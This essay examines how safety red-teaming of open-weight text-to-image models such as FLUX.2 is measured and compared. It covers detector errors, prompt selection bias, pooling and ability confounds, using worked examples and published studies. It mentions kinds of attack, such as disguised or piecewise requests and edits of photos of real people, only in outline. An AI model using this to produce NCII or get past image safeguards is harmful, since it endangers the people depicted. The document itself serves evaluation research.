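*measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)*

Suppose a test catches 90 percent of violating images and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. A model with a true violation rate of 10 percent will have a measured rate of 10.8 percent, and a model with a true rate of 1 percent will have a measured rate of about 2.9 percent. The true rates differ by a factor of 10, but the measured rates differ by a factor of less than 4, and more than two thirds of the images flagged for the safer model are harmless. Missed violations distort the ratio less. With no false alarms, the measured rates would be 9 and 0.9 percent, still a tenfold difference.

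If Cinder's labellers made the same kinds of mistakes on every model, their false alarms would have made FLUX.2's lead look smaller than it was. Labelling errors could have exaggerated the lead only if they differed between models, for instance if the labellers missed more violations in FLUX.2's images or flagged more harmless images from the other models.

### Automatic detectors

Many researchers use automatic detectors because human labelling is slow and expensive, and the images can distress labellers. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes how online platforms have long used image safety classifiers trained on real-world unsafe images. Generated images can differ from these in ways that affect detection. A nudity detector also cannot determine whether the person shown is real, identifiable or consenting.

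NudeNet, a detector that looks for exposed body parts, is common in research on image models. According to *ASCG* (2026), it can label swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe. *TEA* (2026) reports that it also produced false alarms on images from FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier Black Forest Labs model, and suggests that the model's higher resolution and more photorealistic skin may trigger the detector more often. If so, a detector could produce more false alarms for a model that draws skin realistically than for a cruder one, which would bias a comparison between them.

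False alarms can account for a test's whole result. *VisualErase* (2026) presents a method for removing a model's ability to generate nudity. In two sets of attempts to restore that ability, the nudity detector NudeNet indicated success rates of 19.5 and 30.5 percent. A second check, which required recognisable explicit anatomy, found none in either set. The researchers designed this check to avoid false alarms, which biases it towards undercounting. On a labelled sample, it wrongly flagged none of 64 harmless images but missed 4 of 19 that showed explicit anatomy. A score of zero from such a check is good evidence of a low rate, but not proof that no attempt succeeded.

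Detectors can also err in the opposite direction. A safety measure may damage a model so badly that it answers sensitive prompts with unrecognisable images. *ASCG* warns that a detector may find nothing to flag in these images and score the model as safe, and that researchers may miss the damage because they check picture quality only on harmless prompts. They can detect it by checking whether the pictures make sense on the same sensitive prompts used for the safety score.

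Generating more images per prompt produces more false alarms as well as more real successes. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless images and the tester generates 100 images per prompt, about 63 percent of prompts that yield only harmless images will be counted as vulnerabilities. In a test with 100 responses per request, Nguyen and colleagues got very different results from different judges. The share of requests with at least one response judged harmful was 50 percent with their strictest judge, 80 percent with a trained classifier, and 100 percent with a check for the absence of refusal phrases. An informal review by hand gave about 42 percent. Some of the responses that the phrase check counted as harmful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

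A tester also cannot assume that a detector's error rates will be the same on different sets of outputs. Against human labels, the automatic judges in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4 percent of violating responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. In the benchmark itself, they flagged only 18.65 percent of all responses to disguised requests. With the same error rates, they would have flagged at least 37.9 percent, so the labelled responses must have been harder to judge.

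### A stricter measure on more than 200 models

*Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest study of these problems in downloadable image models. It tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three representative types of attack, and also considered risks from how people release models and from unsafe derivatives. Most earlier research had tested a few well-known models under laboratory conditions, so the safety of the many models that people adapt and share was largely unknown.

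The study found that scores based on a detector alone substantially overstated the practical risk, for two reasons. Some pictures did not show what the prompt asked for (semantic drift), and some had visible defects such as malformed bodies (generation artefacts). A detector that responds to local features like exposed skin can flag either kind of picture, even though it would be of little use to the person who requested it.

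Han and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called Advanced ASR (attack success rate), which counts an unsafe image as a success only if it is also semantically valid and visually plausible. If a detector flags 300 of 1,000 images as unsafe, but 120 of those don't match the request and another 60 are badly malformed, 120 remain and the rate falls from 30 to 12 percent. A model that draws poorly would lose a larger share of its flagged images than one that draws well, so the stricter measure could change the models' ranking as well as their rates.

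With this measure, the researchers found that many adapted models kept a meaningful degree of safety even without explicit safeguards added afterwards, though adaptation by other people had weakened safety much more in some models than in others. This is mildly encouraging, since one might have expected nearly every adapted model to comply with any request. But some of the apparent safety may be inability. The measure excludes malformed pictures, so a model that can't draw the requested scene properly scores well.

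The researchers also identified a set of high-risk models. Some openly advertised sexual content, while others looked harmless until systematic testing revealed their unsafe behaviour. A platform that screens models by their names and descriptions would catch only the openly sexual ones. The researchers traced the circumstances in which the high-risk models were released and reported the worst cases to Hugging Face.

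Advanced ASR suits some harms better than others. For NCII, it makes sense to exclude images for semantic drift if they no longer show the person named in the request, because they don't expose that person. A CSAM test, however, should count any sexual image of a child, because such an image is prohibited whether or not it matches the prompt. Excluding malformed images is also hard to justify, because a picture with a distorted hand can still humiliate the person whose face it shows. Testers who use a strict measure should also report the looser count, so that readers can see how many images the additional conditions removed.

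### Severity, realism and use

A count gives every violation the same weight. A suggestive picture that barely qualifies as a violation adds one to the total, and so does a graphic depiction of abuse. Two models with ten vulnerabilities each could differ greatly in the worst image they will produce. Realism matters too, especially for NCII, where a picture that people mistake for a photograph can do more damage than an obvious cartoon.

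Testers can score these qualities separately. *FVH-Bench* (2026), which covers images whose harm comes from what people can do with them, records whether the model refused, how closely the picture matches the prompt, how fully it realises the harmful target, and how useful it would be for misuse. The eleven image generators in that study refused only 2.45 percent of requests on average. The other scores indicated that the resulting pictures were often useful for misuse, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown. A similar scale for NCII could record how recognisable the person is and how explicit the picture is, alongside the yes-or-no label.

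A count also reflects the tester's mix of prompts, which may differ greatly from what people actually request. Suppose a test has 100 open requests and 100 disguised ones. Model A fails on 2 of the open requests and 18 of the disguised ones, a violation rate of 10 percent. Model B fails on 10 open requests and 2 disguised ones, a rate of 6 percent. Model B looks safer on this test, but if 95 percent of real attempts are open requests and 5 percent are disguised, Model A would fail on 2.8 percent of all attempts and Model B on 9.6 percent.

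Testers could reweight the results if they knew the real mix of requests, but nobody records what users ask of downloaded models. Developers with a hosted service could use their logs of attempted misuse as a rough guide. Those logs probably under-represent the most determined abusers, who have good reason to run a model on their own computers, where no one else can see their prompts.

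## Comparing models from different developers

In a fair comparison between developers, only the models differ. But testers have to choose the prompts, the settings, which rival models to include and when to test, and any of these choices can favour one developer. The bias can also work against the company paying for the tests, because some ordinary ways of testing make its model look worse than it is.

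### Prompts written for one model

Red-teamers usually concentrate on their client's model. They try many ideas, keep the ones that work and write variations on them. This is a good way to find faults, but using the resulting prompts to compare models gives a biased result, because the testers chose them for succeeding against the client's model.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts on a client's model and on a rival's. Each model fails on 100 prompts, including 20 on which both fail, so the two are equally vulnerable. If the tester then compares the models on only the 100 prompts that the client's model failed, that model will fail on all 100 (assuming its failures repeat) and the rival on only 20, making the client's model look five times worse.

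Fine-tuning reverses the bias. After the client trains its model against those 100 prompts, the model might fail on only 5 of them while the rival still fails on 20, making the client's model look four times better. But the training may carry over only partly to new prompts. On a fresh set of 1,000, the client's model might fail on 60 and the rival on 100, a real advantage but only by a factor of 1.7.

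Both biases could have affected the FLUX.2 comparison, since Cinder tested the models between rounds of fine-tuning. By the final round, the bias in the client's favour was probably larger, because only Black Forest Labs had trained against Cinder's findings.

The remedy is to compare models on held-out prompts, which the developer has neither seen nor trained against. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how MLCommons does this for text models, using two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from one pool. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems, and a tenth of it is public, so outsiders can see what the benchmark covers. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for grading. It can also rotate in prompts held in reserve. If a system does much worse on the new prompts than on the old ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the old ones, deliberately or not.

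Because MLCommons drew both sets from the same pool, they contain the same kinds of request. A model trained against every kind in the practice set could do well on the official set and still fail against a kind of attack that neither set includes. To check for this, a tester has to withhold whole kinds of attack from the developer or bring in a second team with different ideas. Black Forest Labs lists the kinds of attack that Cinder used but does not say whether the final round included any that the company had not trained against.

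Training a model against familiar kinds of attack is legitimate, and the protection is real if abusers use those attacks. But the model's lead over others may not be the same against attacks in general.

Held-out prompts also become less reliable with reuse. A developer that sees its score, revises the model and repeats the test gradually fits the model to that test, even if it never sees the prompts. It is safest to use the held-out set once, on the version the developer intends to release.

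### Filters, settings and language

Testers should run all models with filters or all of them without. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested unsafe image generation in both DALL·E 2, which OpenAI offers only through its own service, and the open-weight FLUX.1 [schnell]. DALL·E 2's built-in filters rejected a large portion of the unsafe requests before the model made an image. Its score therefore reflects the filters as well as the model, and comparing it with the score of an unfiltered model may make DALL·E 2 look safer than it would be without filters.

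Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that when a hosted system returns nothing, the tester may not know whether a filter blocked the request, the model declined it, or the interface suppressed the answer. With open-weight models, testers can avoid this problem by running the weights alone.

The violation rate also depends on how the tester counts blocked requests. If a filter blocks 60 of 100 requests and 8 of the other 40 produce violating images, the rate is 8 percent if blocked requests count as safe attempts and 20 percent if the tester leaves them out. Either figure can be useful, but a comparison has to use the same one for every model.

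Some tests count only refusals. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) scored four image-editing systems on whether they refused a request, and acknowledges that a system may allow an edit and still produce a harmless picture. That method would be unfair to open-weight models. Without a filter, they generally avoid a violation by drawing something harmless, which a refusal score doesn't count as a success.

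Identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. The fast FLUX.2 [klein] models need far fewer steps than the Base versions. A tester who ran both at four steps would probably get unfinished images from the Base model, and few of those would count as violations. Running each model as its developer recommends is usually better, since most users will do the same. *InGuard* used each developer's recommended resolution, so its images ranged from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels on each side.

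Some image generators come with a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. This rewriting can bias the result in either direction. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make its prompts clearer. GPT-4o refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so a rewriter of this kind could act as an undeclared filter. But a clearer prompt is easier for an image model to follow, and the finished benchmark produced risky images more often than five earlier prompt sets. Clarity was probably only part of the reason, since the researchers had also discarded prompts that didn't work.

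Language could matter in the FLUX.2 comparison because several of the rivals come from Chinese companies, but Black Forest Labs' post does not give the language of Cinder's prompts. If the Chinese companies did most of their safety training in Chinese, their models would look less safe in an English test than in a Chinese test. An English test might also make the models look safer if they understand English less well and fail to draw what the tester requested. *InGuard* used prompts in both languages. The first release of the MLCommons benchmark was in English only, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese planned.

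### Models that take only text

A model that can't accept uploaded pictures faces only the text half of a test like Cinder's. Pooling the two halves into one rate can then reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Model | Text attacks | Image attacks | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (text and images) | 4 of 200 (2 percent) | 40 of 200 (20 percent) | 44 of 400 (11 percent) |
| B (text only) | 10 of 200 (5 percent) | Not tested | 10 of 200 (5 percent) |

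Model B's pooled rate is less than half of Model A's, although Model B failed more than twice as often on the only tests that both models took.

Pooling results can also reverse the ranking of two models that both accept images, if the models are tested with different proportions of text and image attacks. Suppose Model C fails on 2 of 100 text attacks and 60 of 300 image attacks, while Model D fails on 12 of 300 text attacks and 25 of 100 image attacks. Model C has the lower failure rate on text (2 percent against 4) and on images (20 percent against 25), but its pooled rate is 15.5 percent and Model D's is about 9 percent.

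Every FLUX.2 model accepts both text and pictures. Pooling text and image attacks therefore understates FLUX.2's lead over text-only rivals if image attacks succeed more often, and overstates it if text attacks do. Most of the editing models in the AI Forensics test complied, which suggests that image attacks are fairly easy, so pooling may well have understated FLUX.2's lead in the published comparison.

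Black Forest Labs applied its rule to "models or model families", which adds another uncertainty. If a developer has separate models for generating and editing pictures, the family's rate may combine two models with quite different safeguards. Reporting separate rates for text and image inputs for each model would solve both problems. Testers who want a single figure can weight the two rates equally for every model that takes both kinds of input, and compare text-only models on text alone.

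### Which rivals, which prompts and when

The September 2026 tests in *InGuard* show how much a lead can depend on the opponent. A team at Alibaba, which develops competing image models, ran FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base and four rivals on six sets of pornographic prompts. The rivals were Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen-Image-2512, HunyuanImage-2.1 and InternVL-U. The table gives the share of images that an automatic annotator flagged:

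| Prompt set | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | Best rival | Worst rival | Lead over best | Lead over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3.21 percent | 4.26 percent | 16.49 percent | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| T2ISafety | 2.96 percent | 8.86 percent | 19.15 percent | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Six-CD | 11.17 percent | 17.02 percent | 55.32 percent | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| RevGen | 30.50 percent | 47.08 percent | 76.92 percent | 1.5 | 2.5 |
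| Adversarial set 1 | 1.24 percent | 2.66 percent | 25.53 percent | 2.1 | 21 |
| Adversarial set 2 | 52.78 percent | 44.83 percent | 60.34 percent | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The FLUX.2 model had the lowest rate on five of the six sets. This result supports Black Forest Labs' ranking and is more credible because it came from a competitor. But the worst rival's rate was at least ten times the FLUX.2 model's on only one set, and the best rival's was never more than three times as high. Even for a single rival, HunyuanImage-2.1, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 21 times the FLUX.2 model's, depending on the prompt set. A developer who chose the prompt set after seeing these results could have advertised almost any ratio in that range.

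The 21-fold lead is also very imprecise. On the four sets other than RevGen and adversarial set 2, every percentage for three of the rivals matches a whole number of images out of 188, so each set probably had about 188 images per model. The FLUX.2 model's 1.24 percent would then be about two images, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from about 5 to more than 80.

The comparison also depends on which harm is tested. On RevGen's gore prompts, all five models had rates between 72 and 91 percent, so the highest rate was less than 1.3 times the lowest. Black Forest Labs' measures to suppress sexual content don't seem to have reduced gore much.

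A newer version of a model can do better on one harm and worse on others. Zhang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit pornography for 97.6 percent of the relevant prompts, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 for 83.4 percent. But averaged over all 14 kinds of risk, the newer version did worse, at 92.3 percent against 79.0 percent. Testing an outdated version of a rival's model could therefore make the client's model look better or worse, depending on the harm.

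Old prompts tend to make new models look safer than they are. Researchers tuned both adversarial sets in the table against earlier image models, so a low rate on either may show only that the attack is out of date.

Comparisons also go out of date. Companies can change the filters on a hosted service at any time, as *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* warns about its own results. Downloaded weights stay the same, so anyone legally able to run the test can repeat it on the same version years later. But the leading models change over time. A claim about "other popular open-weight models" describes the models popular in February 2026, and it needs exact version names to remain meaningful once newer ones replace them.

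### Who pays and who may publish

Commissioned testing has practical advantages that an outsider can't easily match. The developer can give the tester unreleased checkpoints, including versions from before the safety training, so the tester can measure what the training achieved. The tester can also run several rounds of tests. Most importantly, the developer can fix the problems the tester finds before releasing the model. This is especially important for open-weight models, because a fix after release may come too late.

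The main objection is the conflict of interest. Longpre and colleagues argue that inviting outside evaluators doesn't remove it, because the company still chooses them. A testing firm that hopes for more work has a reason not to disappoint its client, even if nobody asks it to change a number. They also report a strong impression, from informal discussions with colleagues, that personal connections improve access to companies' research programmes. Testers chosen through such connections may share the developer's assumptions about which risks matter.

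Outside testers also find different faults than developers do. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that researchers found after release, including some in text-to-image models and some that appear only in languages with little training data. They consider testing necessary both before and after release.

For ranking rival models, I'd be more concerned about publication than payment.

A developer whose model does badly in a commissioned comparison has little reason to publish the result. Suppose five developers with equally safe models each commission a small comparison, and one model comes out well ahead by chance. If only that developer publishes, the public gets the impression that its model is safer than the others, even though the published numbers are accurate. The same thing can happen if one company tests against eight rivals and reports on five, or tries several prompt sets and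 reports on one. An agreement to publish whatever the result, signed before the test begins, would prevent this regardless of who paid for the test.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reviewed seven major developers and found that none fully protected outsiders who test their systems in good faith. Terms of service often prohibited such research, and researchers risked losing their accounts. Open weights remove much of this difficulty, but the law is a bigger obstacle than the developer when testing for NCII and CSAM.

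Testers who are independent of the developer can still have a stake in the results. Researchers who propose a new safeguard, for instance, benefit from showing that existing models are unsafe without it. This gives them a reason to choose prompts that produce high rates of harmful images, though not necessarily to favour one model over another.

A developer could keep most of the advantages of commissioned testing by paying for tests during development and leaving the final comparison to an organisation that chooses the competing models, writes new prompts and publishes the results. Black Forest Labs instead used Cinder for both the development tests and the final comparison.

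### The T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark

Academic researchers have compared several open models without a developer's commission, though on different harms. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos. Zhang and colleagues ran them on eight open models, with two images per prompt, and counted a prompt as successful if an automatic judge flagged at least one of the two. The table gives the share of successful prompts, from the lowest average to the highest:

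| Model | Average of 14 categories | Explicit pornography |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4 percent | 20.8 percent |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0 percent | 70.7 percent |
| CogView4 | 88.1 percent | 76.0 percent |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8 percent | 97.4 percent |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 88.9 percent | 95.5 percent |
| HiDream | 90.3 percent | 78.1 percent |
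| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3 percent | 83.4 percent |

FLUX.1 [dev], a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, was third worst in both columns, but the way the researchers built the benchmark counted against it. They ran their candidate prompts on FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 and kept only those that produced the intended content on at least one of the two. The tester in the earlier example similarly kept prompts because they had defeated the client.

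The scoring may have added to this bias. For each prompt, the judge checked images against a list of risky elements that annotators had compiled from images generated earlier. If another model produced something risky that wasn't on the list, the judge would have missed it.

A supplementary test gives some idea of how much the prompts affected the rankings. The researchers ran the same eight models on five older prompt sets and on their own, *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, this time with one image per prompt and conventional detectors. FLUX.1 [dev] had the lowest or second-lowest rate on all five older sets, but only the fourth lowest on *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. Stable Diffusion 3 also ranked worse on the new set, where it was second worst. The filtering probably explains some of this, but not all, because CogView4 and HiDream also tended to rank worse and were not used in the filtering. Clearer prompts may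 have helped the newer models draw what the researchers requested.

### The 2026 pre-study of four models

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, tested four open models before adding a safeguard of their own. They used 4,703 I2P prompts covering seven kinds of harm, 1,000 adversarial sexual prompts, and 1,680 prompts covering a broader range of harms that includes fraud and malware. They generated ten images per I2P prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images, flagged it.

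| Model | I2P, share of prompts | I2P, share of images | Adversarial sexual, share of images | Broader harms, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 54.0 percent | 24.7 percent | 15.5 percent | 13.4 percent |
| PixArt | 66.4 percent | 42.6 percent | 21.8 percent | 34.3 percent |
| Qwen-Image | 75.7 percent | 41.7 percent | 25.5 percent | 37.0 percent |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.8 percent | 45.7 percent | 23.2 percent | 26.6 percent |

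FLUX.1 [dev] had the lowest rate on every set. The order of the others depends on the measure. On I2P, PixArt failed on fewer prompts than Qwen-Image but produced a slightly larger share of unsafe images, so its failures were more concentrated on particular prompts. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen-Image, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

The researchers describe a unified configuration, but the settings may have differed between models. Their appendix lists images of 256 by 256 pixels for FLUX.1 [dev] and 512 by 512 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but elsewhere gives 256 by 256 for both. If the sizes differed, the smaller images may have given the detectors less detail to analyse, which would have favoured FLUX.1 [dev]. The researchers also note that a model may cut off a long prompt. Models with different length limits could therefore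 work from different parts of the same prompt.

The pre-study and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* have conflicting results on sexual content. Zhang and colleagues found PixArt far safer than FLUX.1 [dev] on explicit pornography. Xue and colleagues found FLUX.1 [dev] slightly safer on the sexual prompts in I2P, with 16.5 percent of its images flagged compared with 22.7 percent of PixArt's. Both results could be correct for the prompts used. PixArt seems to suppress very explicit requests in particular, and Zhang and colleagues' filtering put FLUX.1 [dev] at a disadvantage.

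### How far the academic results support the tenfold claim

In the pre-study, as in the commercial comparison, a Black Forest Labs model came out safest, but its largest lead over any rival was 2.8-fold. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* does not show even that large a lead. Neither result refutes the tenfold claim, because both studies tested FLUX.1 [dev], which came out more than a year before FLUX.2. *InGuard* is the closest check because it includes one of the five FLUX.2 models, and it supports the ranking much better than the tenfold ratio.

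The tests also cover different harms. All three academic studies counted sexual images of invented adults. A model could readily draw nude invented adults but resist undressing a named person, in which case it would do badly in the academic tests and well in Cinder's.

Automatic scoring may also have made the gaps between models look smaller than they are. On I2P's sexual prompts, the detectors flagged 16.5 percent of FLUX.1 [dev]'s images and 29.6 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's, a ratio of 1.8. If the detectors caught 90 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the harmless ones, the true rates would be about 2 and 19.5 percent, nearly a tenfold difference. These error rates are hypothetical, and 15 percent would be a high rate of false alarms, but counting an image as unsafe when either of two detectors flags it does produce more false alarms than using one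 detector alone.

None of the three studies used uploaded pictures, so they don't show how the FLUX.2 models compare with competing models at altering a photograph of a real person, which is probably the easiest way to make NCII of someone who isn't famous.

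## Comparing models of different size and ability

A model can do well in a safety test because it is bad at generating images. Black Forest Labs reported the fewest vulnerabilities for its smallest FLUX.2 models, the [klein] series. These models may have better safeguards, or they may fail more often at complicated pictures. If they fail more often, their low counts are weak evidence of good safeguards, and a more capable small model with the same safeguards would probably show more vulnerabilities.

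### Why a small model might have fewer vulnerabilities

The [klein] models may have had better safety training. According to Black Forest Labs, they came out on 15 January 2026, about seven weeks after [dev], so the company had more time to learn from Cinder's findings. The model card in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* describes further safety fine-tuning in response to outside tests. If this explains the difference, early [klein] checkpoints should have been about as vulnerable as early [dev] ones, and the difference should have appeared during fine-tuning. The company could also check this explanation by applying its latest fine-tuning to [dev] and repeating the test.

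Distillation is another possible cause. If the examples used in distillation contain no nudity, the smaller model may never learn to draw it. Testing immediately before and after distillation would show whether vulnerabilities disappeared at that stage. Comparing the fast and Base versions at the same size would isolate the effect of training a model to need fewer steps, but not the effect of making it smaller.

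A small model may also be worse at understanding indirect requests. Several of Cinder's attacks disguised the request or asked for a prohibited picture piece by piece, and a model that doesn't understand such a request will draw something harmless. If this explains the [klein] models' advantage, the advantage should be large on indirect requests and small or absent on direct ones. Black Forest Labs could check this by breaking down the results by type of attack.

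A small model may respond to a harmful prompt with an image in which the face or body is so garbled that labellers pass it. This matters especially for NCII, because an image may not count if the person is unidentifiable. Labellers could rate how coherent and recognisable each image is, separately from whether it breaks the rules, and the tester could then compare images of similar quality.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Cinder's checkpoint tests and the labellers' notes may already give Black Forest Labs much of the evidence needed to tell them apart.

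### The rate among usable images

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 harmful prompts on a small model and a large one, with these invented results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable images | 300 | 900 |
| Violating outputs | 30 | 90 |
| Violation rate, all attempts | 3 percent | 9 percent |
| Violation rate, recognisable images only | 10 percent | 10 percent |

The small model's raw rate is a third of the large model's, but only because it produces a third as many recognisable images. When either model draws something recognisable, the result is prohibited one time in ten. The two rates are related as follows:

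*violation rate = share of images that are usable × violation rate among usable images*

The raw rate is the right one for estimating harm from the model as released. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts gets 30 violating images from the small model and 90 from the large one. The reason the other attempts failed does not change the harm to the people depicted.

The rate among usable images is a better guide to how well the mitigation works and whether it would still work in a more capable model. If the developer's next small model can render 900 of the prompts and the mitigation is no better, the raw rate will rise from 3 to 9 percent. Small models do improve; for example, Black Forest Labs has since released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters that leads the company's own blind evaluations of image generation and editing.

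This adjusted rate excludes broken images from both the count of successes and the total number of attempts. The stricter measure that Han and colleagues used excludes them only from the successes.

Removing unusable images from the total can make a good safeguard look useless, because some safeguards work by making the model ignore the prompt or spoil the picture. Suppose a large model could draw 900 of 1,000 prompts, but its safeguard ruins 810 of those pictures and the remaining 90 all violate the rules. The safeguard has prevented nine tenths of the violations, yet the violation rate among usable images is 100 percent. A tester therefore needs a measure of the model's ability that the safeguard doesn't affect.

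### Matched harmless prompts and quality scores

The best way to get such a measure is to write a harmless counterpart for every harmful prompt. Each pair should have the same number of people, a similar setting and level of detail, and equally indirect wording. For an editing test, the tester can use the same uploaded picture and ask for a lawful change of similar complexity, such as putting the person in a winter coat. The success rate on the harmless prompts then estimates how often the model would have complied with the harmful ones if it had no safeguards:

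*share of violations prevented = 1 − (violation rate ÷ success rate on matched harmless prompts)*

If the small model succeeds on 30 percent of the harmless prompts and the large one on 90 percent, the formula gives 90 percent for both (1 − 3/30 and 1 − 9/90). It also gives 90 percent for the model that spoils its pictures, provided the safeguard does not affect harmless requests.

In practice, it is difficult to match harmful prompts with harmless ones that are equally hard to draw. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used a language model to turn captions from news photographs into harmful prompts, then generated images from both the captions and the harmful prompts with five open models. In their human evaluation of 1,500 images, the harmful prompts did not severely reduce realism. The more capable models could produce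 convincing harmful images, and FLUX.1 [dev] made clearly realistic ones in 30.9 percent of cases. But turning a caption into a harmful prompt adds new content to the scene, so the harmful version may have been harder to draw than the original.

Measuring ability on the harmful prompts themselves doesn't distinguish a model that draws harmless pictures because of a safeguard from one that can't draw what was requested. Both would score low on ability and on harm. Across the eleven generators in *FVH-Bench*, the correlation between how closely a model's pictures matched the prompts and how fully they realised the intended harm was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A strong correlation was almost inevitable, because a picture that closely matches a harmful request will usually be harmful.

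Testers should also report general quality scores next to violation rates. Two common ones are CLIPScore, which automatically measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set. Zhang and colleagues used both to compare ways of stopping Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing copyrighted cartoon characters. The unprotected model drew them for 82.6 percent of prompts and had a CLIPScore of 30.97. A method called MACE reduced that rate to 28.1 percent, but the CLIPScore fell to 23.91, so some of the apparent protection may have been general damage to the model. Another method, TRCE, reduced the rate to 15.7 percent with a CLIPScore of 30.40, which is much better evidence of a targeted safeguard. A third method made the model unusable, and the researchers gave it no score.

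A more controlled comparison keeps the model's size and design fixed and changes only the safeguard. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works at Black Forest Labs, compared versions of the same model trained on image collections that differed in how many unsafe pictures they contained. Removing the 1.2 percent of training images that a classifier had flagged reduced unsafe outputs from 20.6 to 16.6 percent. The study also found no measurable loss of quality in 30,000 pictures per model generated from ordinary captions, so lost ability probably does not explain the drop in unsafe outputs.

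General scores can still barely change when a model loses the ability to make a narrow range of lawful pictures. If 1 percent of the prompts in a quality test involve swimwear or medical illustration and the model now fails on all of them, its average success rate falls by at most one percentage point, so testers have to check these subjects separately. A model that does well on other pictures but fails on these has probably lost more than the prohibited content, whether through filtering, fine-tuning or distillation.

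### Elo ratings as a control

The Elo ratings that Black Forest Labs plots beside its violation rates are a weaker control for ability. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer each one's pictures. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of votes:

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64 percent of the votes, and a lead of 9 points to about 51 percent.

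These ratings help to rule out the simplest objection to the comparison between developers, that FLUX.2 is safer only because it produces worse images. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana* reported a text-to-image win rate among voters of 66.6 percent for FLUX.2, compared with 48.1 percent for Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable model in Cinder's tests.

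Ratings based on votes for ordinary pictures don't measure how well a model can draw what the safety test requested. Voters may choose a picture for its lighting or composition, so a model with an attractive style can win many votes even if it regularly draws the wrong thing when a request is indirect. The ratings also compare models only with one another, so two models with equal ratings might both be able to draw what the tester requested, or might both be unable to.

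Text-to-image ratings are an especially poor guide to how well a model edits images. VentureBeat reported that Qwen-Image won 51.3 percent of its text-to-image comparisons but only 36.4 percent of its comparisons that used several uploaded pictures. The opponents differed, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be much better at one task than the other. Some of Cinder's attacks asked models to merge several pictures, an ability that text-to-image ratings predict poorly.

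A little evidence suggests that the [klein] models are good at editing. AIgazine reported that FLUX.2 [klein] 9B had an Elo rating of 1,158 for image editing on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, while a faster version of [dev] had 1,149. These ratings are nearly equal, which is some evidence against the idea that the 9B model is safer because it can't edit pictures properly. However, the ratings don't measure how well it understands disguised requests, and the result may not apply to the 4B models.

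A better chart would plot each model's violation rate against its success rate on matched harmless prompts, separately for generation and editing. Black Forest Labs could still use human votes by having people vote on pictures made from the harmless prompts.

### Whether better understanding makes models less safe

More able models tend to be riskier, but this pattern is much stronger for some harms than for others. Zhang and colleagues ranked their eight open models by general ability. In their results, the rank correlation between ability and average risk works out at about 0.8. It is about 0.9 for drug-related pictures but only 0.1 for explicit pornography, where the least able model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, had the highest rate.

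Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following complicated instructions, such as those for a theft scene in which several objects must relate to one another correctly. Drawing a nude figure requires less of this ability. They also think developers concentrate on preventing pornography, which would further weaken the link between ability and vulnerability. For NCII, ability may therefore matter less for a direct request to undress someone than for an attack that combines several uploaded pictures, although the benchmark did not test uploads.

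Friedrich and colleagues found a similar trend across 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year, but newer models also differ in their training data and safeguards. In the controlled experiments, 23.5 percent of the pictures from a version trained on 100,000 images were unsafe, compared with 20.6 percent from one trained on about 8 million, even though the same share of the training images was unsafe. The researchers suggest that the smaller, less varied collection made the model worse overall, which would mean that a weaker model isn't necessarily safer.

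The March 2026 study *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* examined language understanding directly. It compared two diffusion models, which make images by removing noise, with five multimodal language models, which handle both text and images and are generally better at interpreting complicated language. The researchers ran 1,184 unsafe prompts ten times on each model, producing 82,880 image-text pairs. They turned off all external safety mechanisms such as filters, but any safeguards trained into the weights remained.

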